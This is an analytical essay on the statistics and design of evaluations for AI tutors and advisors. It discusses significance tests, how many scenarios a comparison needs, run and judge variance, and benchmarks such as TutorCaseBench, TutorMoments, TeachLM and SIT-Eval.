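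Preferences depend partly on order, because judges favour the reply they see first. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply was shown first than when it was shown second. If two advisors were equally good and one was always shown first, an effect of that size would make it win about 54% of comparisons. Kumar and colleagues mention order effects as a known problem but don't report whether they showed the replies in both orders.

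Real people used METIS for much longer than the judges' short conversations lasted. Fifty testers reported between 16 and 41 hours of use, with a median of 24, and then filled in a survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings ranged from 4.08 for understanding their goals to 4.30 for the overall experience, and 90% said they would use it again. They rated only METIS, so the survey can't show whether they would have rated GPT-5 or Claude just as highly after similar use. The researchers present the results as purely descriptive.

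### The p-value

Five scenarios are very few for a significance test. Subtracting GPT-5's final score from METIS's in each scenario gives five paired differences. If the two advisors were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs would be equally likely. An exact sign-flip test counts how many of these combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Even if METIS won all five scenarios, the all-positive and all-negative combinations would both count, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. A sixth scenario would lower the minimum to 2/64, or about 0.03.

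Other researchers use this test on scripted conversations. *Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) applies it to differences within each script and treats each script as one observation, because turns from the same script are not independent. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how much accents and background noise harm voice agents. They had 90 scenarios, enough to make the smallest possible p-value practically zero.

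Kumar and colleagues must have used a different test to get 0.043, but they don't name it. They may have used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with the ranks of the differences. If all five differences favour METIS, the test's usual normal approximation gives 0.043, while the exact version gives 0.0625. Five differences in METIS's favour would also fit their remark that its higher final scores are consistent across scenarios. The p-value for Claude fits less well, since five differences of distinct sizes can give 0.225 or 0.345 under the same approximation, but no value in between.

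A paired t-test could produce both p-values, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five differences are too few to check that. If the researchers used this test, the differences between METIS and GPT-5 had a standard deviation of about 0.067, and the 95% confidence interval for METIS's lead runs from just above zero to 0.17. They could also have entered 15 scores per advisor, one from each judge in each scenario. That would exaggerate the evidence, because the three judges in each scenario read the same conversation.

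Testing against two rivals also makes it more likely that at least one comparison will produce a low p-value by chance. Under the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Bogavelli and colleagues used for their many comparisons, the lower of two p-values has to be below 0.025, so a p-value of 0.043 is too high.

METIS may still be the better advisor in conversation, since a better advisor would often win five out of five. But if the two were equally good, one or the other would win all five about once in 16 tries.

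The evidence that the two formats give different results is even weaker, and it isn't firm for either rival. A small true advantage over GPT-5 would be compatible with both the 54% and the 0.088. The p-value of 0.289 for Claude doesn't show that METIS and Claude are equal in conversation, because a test with only five scenarios would miss most moderate differences.

### How many scenarios a comparison needs

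The number of scenarios depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect and how much the paired differences vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. In its simplest form, for scenarios, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ².

Here δ is the true average difference and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. For δ = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the result is 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 31.4, which rounds up to 32 scenarios.

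| Standard deviation of paired differences | True difference 0.05 | True difference 0.088 | True difference 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 126 | 41 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 283 | 92 | 71 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many scenarios. The smallest numbers in the table are somewhat too low, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known.

With five scenarios and a standard deviation of 0.2, an evaluator would detect a true difference of 0.1 at most one time in five. The true difference would have to be about 0.25 to be detected four times in five. Significant differences in a study this small also tend to be larger than the true difference, because only an unusually large observed difference can reach significance.

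The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, and it may be too high for METIS. The t-test calculation implied 0.067. If that is right, about five scenarios would be enough to detect a difference of 0.088. But that estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only five differences. Its 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.19, and the top of that range would require more than 20 times as many scenarios as the bottom. A pilot with 10 or 15 scenarios would be a better basis for planning.

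Anand's measurements also support this. With a single judge, three common chatbot benchmarks can reliably separate two systems only if their scores differ by at least 0.41 to 0.61 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the benchmark. METIS's lead over GPT-5 converts to 0.22 points on that scale. The comparison is rough because Kumar and colleagues used three judges and a more specific rubric, which should help detect smaller differences. But they had only five scenarios, while the benchmarks have 80 to 805 questions.

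Pairing reduces these numbers. Some scenarios are hard for every advisor, and subtracting one advisor's score from the other's on the same scenario removes that shared difficulty. If the two advisors' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference and therefore the number of scenarios needed.

### What more runs can reduce

Instead of writing new scenarios, an evaluator can run the old ones again, which is much less work. Whether this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Combining Miller's formula with the judge term in Anand's gives an approximate variance for the average difference between two advisors:

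V = σ²(scenario)/n + σ²(run)/(nK) + σ²(judge)/J.

There are n scenarios, K runs of each scenario and J judges. The scenario term reflects how much the true difference between the advisors varies across scenarios. The run term reflects chance in the conversations, such as a student mentioning her laptop in one run but not in another. The judge term reflects how much judges differ in their leaning towards one advisor. Only the run term contains K, so more runs reduce only that term.

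Suppose that the variance of 0.04 in the sample-size example consists of 0.015 from scenarios and 0.025 from runs, and that judges add 0.0025.

| Design | Conversations per advisor | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 scenarios, 1 run, 3 judges | 5 | 0.094 |
| 5 scenarios, 5 runs, 3 judges | 25 | 0.070 |
| 25 scenarios, 1 run, 3 judges | 25 | 0.049 |
| 25 scenarios, 1 run, 6 judges | 25 | 0.045 |

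For the same number of conversations, new scenarios help more than repeated runs because they reduce the run term just as much and also reduce the scenario term. Repeated runs make sense when good scenarios are hard to write but conversations are easy to run. Leaving judges aside, running each scenario five times would cut the number of scenarios needed in the earlier calculation from 32 to 16, but raise the number of conversations per advisor from 32 to 80.

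METIS and the systems it was compared with each had one conversation per scenario, so nobody can separate variation between scenarios from variation between runs in the results. Kumar and colleagues offer a reproducible mode with a fixed model version, replayed tool outputs and a temperature of zero (temperature controls how random a model's wording is). This lets other researchers check the numbers, but it hides the variation between runs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions, which triples in one of his examples.

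Run variation can be large in practice. Bogavelli and colleagues ran 213 customer-service scenarios five times each with four voice agents and had the model judge score every conversation three times. On the judge-scored measures, differences between runs of the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in an agent's scores. Differences between scenarios accounted for at most 42%, and the judge's inconsistency accounted for 6% to 38%. The conversations were phone calls about flights, staff benefits and IT problems, so the shares may differ for tutors and advisors.

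Their results also suggest that outcomes are noisier than ratings of single turns. With one run per scenario, the 95% range for an agent's average was 0.020 wide for conciseness, which the judge scores turn by turn, and 0.085 wide for task completion. Three runs reduced the range for task completion to 0.034. Part of the gap arises because task completion is scored as all or nothing, while conciseness has intermediate marks. An outcome score can be the more sensitive measure only if assistants' outcomes differ enough to outweigh the extra noise.

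Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons on benchmarks with single questions, random variation in models' answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over many answers lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In an example by Miller, that variance is a third of the total, so averaging two answers per question reduces the total by a third, averaging four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

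Pairing doesn't remove all the scenario variation either. Some scenarios suit one system more than another, and Bogavelli and colleagues found this effect in all 22 combinations of measure and subject area they tested. It made up between 4% and 18% of the variance. For METIS, a scenario with an attached paper would probably suit one system more than another. Running the five getting-started scenarios a hundred times would measure performance on getting started very precisely, but it wouldn't measure performance on drafts.

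Error bars from repeated runs can therefore make results look more certain than they are. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), another test of voice agents, runs each agent through 100 scenarios three times, for a total of 3,300 phone calls. Its error bars cover only the variation between runs, and its documentation states that they leave out uncertainty from the choice of scenarios and from the grader.

Repeating the judge's scoring has the same limitation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Its reliability was therefore 1.000, but a judge with poor criteria would also have achieved that. Technical faults can also inflate consistency. In Anand's study, the judges looked perfectly consistent until he noticed that 99.8% of the repeated judgements were stored copies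 of earlier answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that agreement between runs applies only to one combination of judge and prompt. An evaluator has to change the judge or reword its instructions to learn whether the result holds more widely.

Kumar and colleagues used three judges from different developers, which is much better than asking one judge three times but doesn't protect against a preference that all three share. METIS puts two labelled explanations in every reply, one for the intuition behind its advice and one for why the advice is principled. The student-rubric judges had instructions to ignore headings and templates, but if the explanations impressed all three anyway, adding more scenarios and runs would not remove the advantage this gave METIS.

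## Tests that score one reply to a fixed conversation

The easiest way to test more than the five scenarios Kumar and colleagues used is to have every assistant add one reply to the same fixed transcript, and to score only that reply. Researchers tested dialogue systems this way before large language models, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) recounts, and critics objected even then that the scores did not measure how a system performs over a whole conversation.

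Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, define the task for tutors. The history is

H = {(T₁, S₁), (T₂, S₂), …, (Tₜ, Sₜ)},

where Tᵢ is the tutor's i-th message and Sᵢ the student's answer to it. In the latest message or messages, the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. The assistant writes the next message, Tₜ₊₁.

Suppose the conversation ends with Hanna writing, "I got 3x − 4 for the left side." Assistant A gives her the correct expansion, 3x − 12. Assistant B asks how many 4s she would subtract if she wrote the bracket out three times. The judge can compare these replies directly because both respond to the same mistake.

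The format also saves a lot of work. A test with 1,500 fixed histories needs 1,500 replies from each assistant. The same number of live conversations, each with five replies and four student messages, would need 13,500 messages per assistant, and the judge would have to read them all. Scores also depend less on chance, because only one reply per history can vary between runs.

But Hanna never answers B's question, so the judge has to guess whether it would have helped her. The history also helps A, because it includes working that A never saw in its own conversation, where it solved the equation straight away. SafeTutors, which fixes only the student's messages over several turns, couldn't show Hanna's reaction either.

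### General and case-specific criteria

Maurya and colleagues built MRBench from 192 unfinished mathematics conversations. In 60, real tutors teach primary school pupils, and in the other 132 a human tutor teaches a language model that plays the student. Seven models each wrote the next reply, and human annotators labelled each reply on eight points: whether it recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, offers useful guidance, makes the next step clear, fits what the student said, has an encouraging tone and sounds human. The researchers found that models such as GPT-4 answered questions well but were often less competent as tutors.

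The same eight points apply to every conversation, and revealing the answer always counts as a fault. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) describes a more specific approach by the data company Scale, in which experts wrote about ten criteria for each of 1,500 conversations. A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and a minor one a weight of 1, while a serious fault can have a weight of −5. A reply that meets one critical criterion but gives away the answer to a student who wanted only a hint could therefore score zero.

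GPT-5 scored highest of the 15 models, at 55.65%. However, the team kept a conversation only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do with a typical student.

OpenAI's HealthBench scores health advice with a rubric for each case. In each of its 5,000 conversations, the model has to give the best possible reply to the user's last message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. Language models generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians listed. For a successor, *HealthBench Professional*, physicians wrote the conversations themselves while using a version of ChatGPT for clinicians.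 At least three physicians worked on each rubric.

This format suits advice that has to be right immediately, such as sending someone to an emergency department. It is less suitable when the advisor needs more information first. If a user complains of stomach pain and the model asks how long it has lasted, the question can earn points under the rubric, but the test can't show what the model would have advised if the user had answered "three weeks".

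### TutorCaseBench: students who refuse, withdraw or break down

Most tutoring tests feature cooperative students. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), by a team from KAIST in South Korea and other institutions, instead draws its students from published case studies. The team started with 4,755 papers in ERIC, a US database of education research, and kept 300 that describe concretely what a student did, in what setting, and how the teacher responded.

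Language models turned these papers into test items. They first copied out passages about each student's behaviour and what teachers tried, marking each strategy as effective or ineffective, and as suited to the moment, the long term or both. From these passages they wrote 923 scenarios, each with a persona and a hidden list of strategies. For each scenario they wrote a dialogue with three tutor turns and three student turns. The tutor stays neutral, and the dialogue ends with the student's difficult behaviour, such as refusing a task. They then turned the effective strategies into rubrics, which average 2.9 yes-or-no criteria for immediate replies and 2.45 for long-term plans.

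The tested model sees the dialogue and one sentence about the task and setting. It has to write what the tutor should say or do next in 824 items and plan support for the coming weeks in another 736. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, counts the answer as a success if it meets at least one criterion.

| Model | Immediate replies | Long-term plans | All 1,560 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 43.3% | 55.8% |
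| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 35.2% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.6% | 37.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 19.0% | 31.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result of the 11 models, at 55.8%, but it led GPT-5.5 by only about 17 items. The 95% interval for Claude's score would be about 53% to 58% if all the items were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because the items cover only 518 students or groups of students. The 24-point gap between Claude and Llama is much too large to be due to chance.

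All 11 models did better on immediate replies than on long-term plans. This could be partly because the long-term rubrics have fewer criteria, which gives a plan fewer chances to meet one. But the share of criteria met also fell, from 35.8% to 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on immediate replies but fifth on plans, so a good next reply doesn't guarantee a good plan. Neither task shows whether a model could carry out its plan, because no student responds to it.

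The success rule is lenient because a reply needs to meet only one criterion. Claude met just 28.8% of the criteria on average. The team chose this rule because the criteria describe alternative ways of helping, and requiring several would reward broad, vague replies. But a reply that tries three approaches at once has three chances to match, even though it might overwhelm an upset child. The rule is also strict, because a reply fails if it helps in a sensible way that the case study doesn't mention.

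The team looked at 50 items that every model failed. In one, a student calls herself "stupid" and refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong. The documented response was to check that the work was accurate before she presented it. The models instead told her that mistakes were fine, which left her believing she had made some. A judge can see this weakness in a single reply.

In a less clear case, a student with language difficulties takes "5 times more" to mean addition and writes 10. The documented help was to use simpler words, such as "double" or "triple". Some models corrected him or explained multiplication, and others asked why he had added the numbers. Hanna's assistant B would have asked this too, and the student's answer might have revealed the language problem. But the test ends before he can answer, so the question counts as a failure along with the explanations.

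Twelve students experienced in reading academic papers checked a sample of the material against the original papers. They judged the rubrics fully supported in 69% of ratings and partly supported in the rest. One complained that the lines in a dialogue felt "more like separate monologues than a natural conversation". These checks tested whether the material was faithful to the papers, not whether a reply that meets the rubric would help a new student.

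### Four, six and eight turns

The team also tested whether dialogue length matters by generating new four-turn and eight-turn dialogues for 130 student profiles, a quarter of the total. The rubrics stayed the same. The models succeeded in 45.8% of items after four turns, 46.6% after six and 46.8% after eight. The rank correlation between the models' results was 0.916 between four and six turns and 0.911 between six and eight, where 1 means an identical order.

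These correlations are high, but many models can still change rank at this level. If ten of the 11 models swapped places with a neighbour in five separate pairs, the correlation would still be 0.955. The extra changes in rank may not be due to length, since the dialogues were also new. When the team had Claude or GPT models build the whole test from a quarter of the papers, the correlations with the Gemini-built version were 0.943 and 0.925.

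The result supports the choice of six turns for this benchmark. Adding or removing two turns before the difficult moment makes little difference to the success rate, and shorter dialogues take less work to write and check.

Conversation length may still matter for tutoring, because each model wrote only one reply, whether the dialogue had four turns or eight. None of them had to keep track of its own promises, correct its own mistakes or respond to a student bored by its earlier replies. The longer dialogues also came from the same scenario and ended in the same behaviour as the shorter ones, so they didn't necessarily contain more information. An eight-turn live conversation would be a different test, because the model would write half of it.

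### How much a borrowed history matters

Two studies measure what happens when a model continues a conversation it didn't produce. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests general assistants on everyday advice about subjects such as travel, health and money. A simulated user gradually adds or changes requirements, and the final reply either passes or fails. In one scenario, a beginner's Excel inventory tracker grows into a system for several shops, and the user asks for a timeline to build it within a couple of months. The correct answer is that this isn't feasible.

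The researchers looked for pairs of models that had received opposite verdicts on the same scenario after holding their own conversations. They then gave one model the other's conversation and had it write only the final reply. When a model that had failed took over a successful conversation, it passed in 62.5% of cases, and when a model that had passed took over a failed one, it failed in 60.4%. Because the original verdicts were opposite, even a verdict that changed by chance would match the other model's. But when models continued their own earlier conversations, at most 3.6% of verdicts changed, so chance explains very little of the effect.

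This barely shows in the average pass rate, which on 200 matched cases was 32.5% with a fixed history and 36.5% with a live simulated user, a difference small enough to be chance. A fixed-history test can therefore give roughly the right average while passing and failing assistants on the wrong scenarios. In the Excel example, a model that would have warned the user at the third request may be given a conversation in which another assistant has already agreed to everything.

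Giving every model the same history can still distort a comparison if the history affects some models more than others. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, tested this with chatbots that play fictional characters. In five long conversations, they kept the user's messages and the events unchanged but rewrote the character's messages in a better and a worse style. Four models then continued both versions. On a five-point scale, their replies averaged 4.64 after the better history and 4.30 after the worse one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.57 points lower after the worse history, while GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10 lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks between the two versions, although only 0.01 points separated them in one.

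To check whether the judge simply gave higher marks to anything that followed well-written text, Zhu and colleagues kept the replies and swapped the histories that the judge saw. Replies written after the worse history fell from 4.30 to 3.85 when the judge saw them after the better one, probably because they looked poor next to the better text. The models had therefore written better replies after better histories. The size of the effect may not carry over to tutoring, because role-play depends more on style and five conversations is a small sample. TutorCaseBench's neutral tutor turns should reduce the effect, but they also prevent the test from measuring how a model continues after its own good or bad start.

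### TutorMoments: a real session with a short continuation

*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, presents TutorMoments, a test that combines a fixed conversation history with a few live turns. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US research institute, and its partners built the test from transcripts of real one-to-one mathematics sessions with American pupils in grades 2 to 7. Experienced mathematics teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier to approach (scaffolding) and asking the pupil to do harder thinking. They also marked where the tutor's decision began.

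The test uses 520 of these moments, 260 of each kind. The model receives the real transcript up to the marked point and takes over as tutor. It writes three messages, and a simulated student replies to the first two. The judge scores the three tutor messages together, so this isn't strictly a test of one reply. If assistant B asked a question here, the student would answer it, and B would have two more messages in which to use the answer.

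In an example from Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a pupil said "four fourths" but didn't explain what it means. The human tutor explained that the same number over itself equals 1, then asked about 2/2. A model that took over from the tutor asked what you have if you have all four pieces of a pizza cut into four. When the simulated pupil answered that it was one whole, the model asked about 5/5 and then moved on to 2/5 + 3/5.

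The first two scores are the shares of moments in which the tutor did what the teachers thought appropriate without helping too much. The third is the share of all moments in which it avoided helping too much. Each model was tested with a plain prompt to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and with a detailed prompt that described the trade-off between support and challenge that the judge would score.

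| Tutor | Gives support when needed: plain / detailed | Asks for harder thinking when appropriate: plain / detailed | Avoids too much help: plain / detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 / 0.858 | 0.208 / 0.831 | 0.462 / 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.792 | 0.437 / 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 / 0.896 | 0.223 / 0.712 | 0.546 / 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 / 0.885 | 0.158 / 0.646 | 0.598 / 0.817 |
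| GPT 5.5 | 0.269 / 0.773 | 0.046 / 0.531 | 0.173 / 0.665 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 / 0.712 | 0.088 / 0.492 | 0.379 / 0.623 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.181 / 0.738 | 0.023 / 0.404 | 0.188 / 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain prompt, the models rarely asked for harder thinking and often helped too much. The detailed prompt raised the average score for harder thinking from 0.12 to 0.63. It also changed the ranking on this measure, moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from fifth to second. A comparison of tutors can therefore depend heavily on which tutors' instructions cover the judge's criteria, which was also a concern with METIS.

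The human scores don't show that these models tutor better than people. The teachers looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the sample contains unusually many human mistakes. The human tutors also had no prompt explaining the scoring.

The score for harder thinking is the least reliable. The teachers who commented on whether a moment called for harder thinking agreed unanimously in only 63% of cases. In human tutoring sessions, the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found 55% of the challenges that teachers had described, compared with 90% of the scaffolding. The tutors could therefore be asking for harder thinking more often than the table suggests. Two of the tested tutors are also Claude models, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may prefer their own outputs.

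A tutor can also score well without telling the two kinds of moment apart. Over three messages, it can give some support and ask the pupil to explain an answer, which satisfies either criterion as long as it doesn't help too much. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of actions that each tutor used in the two situations. Their measure is

D(R‖S) = Σ p_R(a) · log(p_R(a) / p_S(a)),

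where p_R(a) is the share of action a among the tutor's actions when harder thinking is appropriate, and p_S(a) is its share when support is appropriate. If a tutor uses the same mix in both, D is 0. For Claude Opus 4.8, D was 0.182 with the plain prompt and 0.181 with the detailed one, although its score for harder thinking had quadrupled. It may simply have challenged pupils more often everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did become more selective, with D rising from 0.132 to 0.345. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview* later explained that these figures came from only about 100 moments per model and prompt, and that the calculation had pulled them all towards zero.

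In the live part of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the pupil from a description of the real child's behaviour and misconceptions. It can also read the rest of the original session, which should help it keep making the child's mistakes. In pilot runs, it still learned unnaturally well, so Zhang and colleagues use the simulated pupil only to keep the conversation going. They score only what the tutor does and don't measure learning.

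## Language models that play the student or client

In TutorMoments, a simulated pupil writes only two messages, at the end of a long real conversation. In other tests, a language model writes all of the student's messages. The results of those tests depend heavily on how freely the simulator can react and on who decides when the conversation is over.

### One run from start to finish

A language model simulating Hanna receives her persona, including the mistake with brackets that she is unaware of, and rules for releasing information, such as giving her working only if the tutor asks for it. Without such a rule, the simulator might reveal the mistake in its first answer, and assistants A and B would both seem to have found it. The tutor receives only its role and Hanna's opening message.

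A program then passes messages between the two models. It adds the tutor's reply to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the simulator, then adds the simulator's answer and sends it all back to the tutor. Both models receive the same conversation, but only the simulator receives the persona.

After each exchange, the program has to decide whether to continue. The simplest rule is a limit on the number of turns, which is worth having in any case because two language models can keep thanking each other indefinitely. A separate model can judge whether the conversation has reached a natural end. The simulator can also end the conversation itself, though it may do so too early. Or the tested assistant can end it by committing to an answer, in which case the test also covers whether the assistant stops gathering information at the right point.

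Finally, the evaluator scores the transcript. A program can count words, turns and questions. A model judge scores anything that requires understanding. The judge usually gets the hidden part of the persona along with the transcript, because it needs a description of Hanna's mistake to check whether the tutor found it.

### A student trained on tutoring records

Most evaluators create a simulated student by describing one in a prompt. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) instead trained one on records of real students. They had found that prompted students lacked variety and that they themselves, despite years of experience in the field, were poor at impersonating a student. The records come from Polygence, a company run by Perczel and Chow that matches school students with PhD-level tutors for research projects. Polygence has records of more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions.

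Software transcribed the recorded video calls, worked out who was speaking, and removed personal details and interruptions such as "uh-huh". The researchers then trained a Gemini model on the students' side of a large random sample of projects. During training, the model's standing instructions contained an ID for the project, so it learned to associate each ID with the way one student talks. To simulate a particular student in a test, the researchers use the same instructions with the same ID and add a list of everything the student revealed about themselves in the original conversation.

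Training brought the simulated student's messages closer in length to those of real students. A prompted student averaged 66 words per message when talking to GPT-4, while real students averaged about 26.

In a test, the simulated student and a tutor model exchange messages until a model judge detects that the conversation has ended or they reach a turn limit. Ten simulated students each talk to the tutor ten times, so every result comes from 100 conversations. Perczel and colleagues chose these numbers so that repeating the evaluation would give similar results, but each repeat of the evaluation uses the same ten students. With the variances from the earlier sample-size example, and leaving judges aside, 100 conversations with ten students are about as informative as one conversation each with 23 students.

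The six measures describe the tutor's style and what it found out about the student.

| Measure | Human tutors | Most models without special training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Known facts about the student uncovered | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
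| Asks about coding skills before a coding project | almost always | 50–80% |

The gaps are large, but some of them have little to do with teaching. The human figures come from spoken video calls booked for an hour, and people who talk for an hour take many short turns. A chatbot doesn't have to fill an hour, but if it resolved Hanna's problem with brackets in ten turns, it would score worse on wrapping up than one that needed 80.

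The human tutor scores 100% for uncovering facts because the researchers built the list of facts from what that tutor found out in the same conversation. Another good tutor would have learned a somewhat different set, as Perczel and colleagues point out, so there is no meaningful human score to compare with the models' 40–45%.

The question about coding skills is the most convincing of the six. It doesn't depend on speech or length, and a tutor who skips it may assign a project the student can't do. About a fifth of Polygence's coding projects have problems with their scope or the student's skills, even though the tutors nearly always check.

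Claude let the student talk most, Google's LearnLM kept the conversation going longest, and GPT-5 was best at asking about coding skills. None of the measures scores the final outcome, such as whether the student left with a feasible project. For Polygence's real students, a natural outcome is whether a project leads to something they can show, such as a paper or a podcast, and over 80% of completed projects do. This outcome can't be measured with simulated students, because they can't spend six months on a project.

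The researchers also trained two tutor models on the tutors' side of the records, and both came closer to the human figures on all six measures. The students' share of the words doubled and the conversations became 50% longer. Since the simulated student, the tutor's training and the human standard all come from Polygence's records, the results show that the models learned to talk more like Polygence's tutors, but not that anyone would learn more from them. Perczel and colleagues call the measures proxies and say any model could do well on them by following a few simple instructions.

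### Nine actions drawn at random

A simulated student that behaves like an average one rarely panics or changes the subject, so a test may contain only a handful of such moments. A tutor with millions of users will meet them every day. In SIT-Eval, Mussabayev and colleagues make them common by drawing the student's next action at random from nine equally likely options: an ambiguous response, confusion about something specific, being stuck, a distraction, an emotional outburst, a nudge, a correct step, an incorrect step and a full solution.

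The action takes priority over everything the tutor has said. If assistant B asks Hanna what she wrote after removing the brackets and the draw is a distraction, she asks about the weather. In the notation used earlier,

qₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | hₜ, rₜ, aₜ₊₁),

where aₜ₊₁ is the action for the next turn. The tutor's reply rₜ can change how Hanna words her message, but not which of the nine things she does. A random seed fixes the sequence of actions for each problem, so every tutor faces the same situations in the same order. This avoids most of the mismatch that fixed messages produce while putting equal pressure on every tutor.

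The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first checks whether the student carried out the action, and doesn't assess the tutor if the student didn't. It then decides whether the tutor followed each rule that applies. There are 12 rules, such as asking only one leading question, responding to the student's feelings and finding out what an unclear message means. For example, three rules apply to a distraction and four to an incorrect step. The total score is the share of these checks that the tutor passes across conversations about 100 school mathematics problems.

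| Tutor and prompt | Total | Doesn't reveal new information | Clarifies unclear messages | Isn't distracted | Accepts a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5, plain | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
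| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| SocraticLM (trained as a tutor) | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, detailed | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (trained to solve problems) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Claude with the plain prompt and Gemini with the detailed one both scored 0.73 in total. Gemini was much better at withholding information, but it accepted a correct final answer only half as often. When both used the plain prompt, Llama came within four points of Gemini's total, although it withheld information in 32% of cases and Gemini did so in 79%. That difference would matter to a school worried about chatbots doing students' homework, but it barely shows in the total scores.

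The detailed prompt contains all 12 rules, so the tutor can see what the judge will look for. It raised the totals of four of the five general models by an average of seven points. GPT-5 was the exception, mainly because 265 of its 650 replies were empty. A reader who saw only the model's score of 0.62 could mistake this technical fault for mediocre teaching.

### How far to trust the rule scores

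To test the judge, Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 conversations in which Claude played both student and tutor and broke a rule on purpose in half of the tutor's replies. The judge, also Claude, was right in 2,655 of 3,145 verdicts, or 84.4%. Its accuracy was 100% on responding to feelings but 77% on revealing information, which accounted for more than a fifth of the verdicts.

The judge also failed a good reply 2.36 times as often as it passed a bad one. With half the replies good and half bad, this implies a flawless tutor would score only about 0.78. Claude scored 0.82 in the benchmark, so the judge must have been more accurate or more lenient there, and the 84.4% doesn't apply directly to the benchmark results.

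Three experts checked 100 of the generated conversations and found errors in 0.85% of 1,292 items. The paper's abstract gives 1,292 as the number of turns in the whole benchmark, which must be a mistake because GPT-5 had 650 turns in one of its two runs and the benchmark covers 14 combinations of model and prompt. The number fits the experts' task if they checked a student message and a tutor reply in each of 646 exchanges.

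Over five runs of the benchmark, the two best tutors with the detailed prompt averaged total scores of 0.82 (Claude) and 0.71 (Gemini), each with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their scores for clarifying unclear messages varied far more, averaging 0.38 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.07. The table's scores of 0.47 and 0.31 are therefore high by chance. One run is enough to rank these two tutors overall, but not to measure how well they clarify unclear messages, because so few messages are unclear.

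Because Claude was judging itself, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the two tutors. Claude still led, 84.3% to 79.0%. The researchers write that this preserves the original five-point gap, but the gap in their main results is nine points. The ranking seems reliable, but the size of Claude's lead depends on the judge, and each judge's scores were relatively more favorable to the model from its own developer.

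The random actions also affect the scores. In one published conversation, the student has to divide $100 in a ratio of 3 to 2 and subtract $10 from the larger share. It says it is stuck and asks for help, then gives the correct answer in its next message, only because that action was drawn at random. Claude asks to see the first step and fails two rules, one against questioning a correct answer and one requiring a summary at the end. Many teachers would have asked the same thing, since a child who couldn't divide 100 by 5 a minute ago has probably copied the answer.

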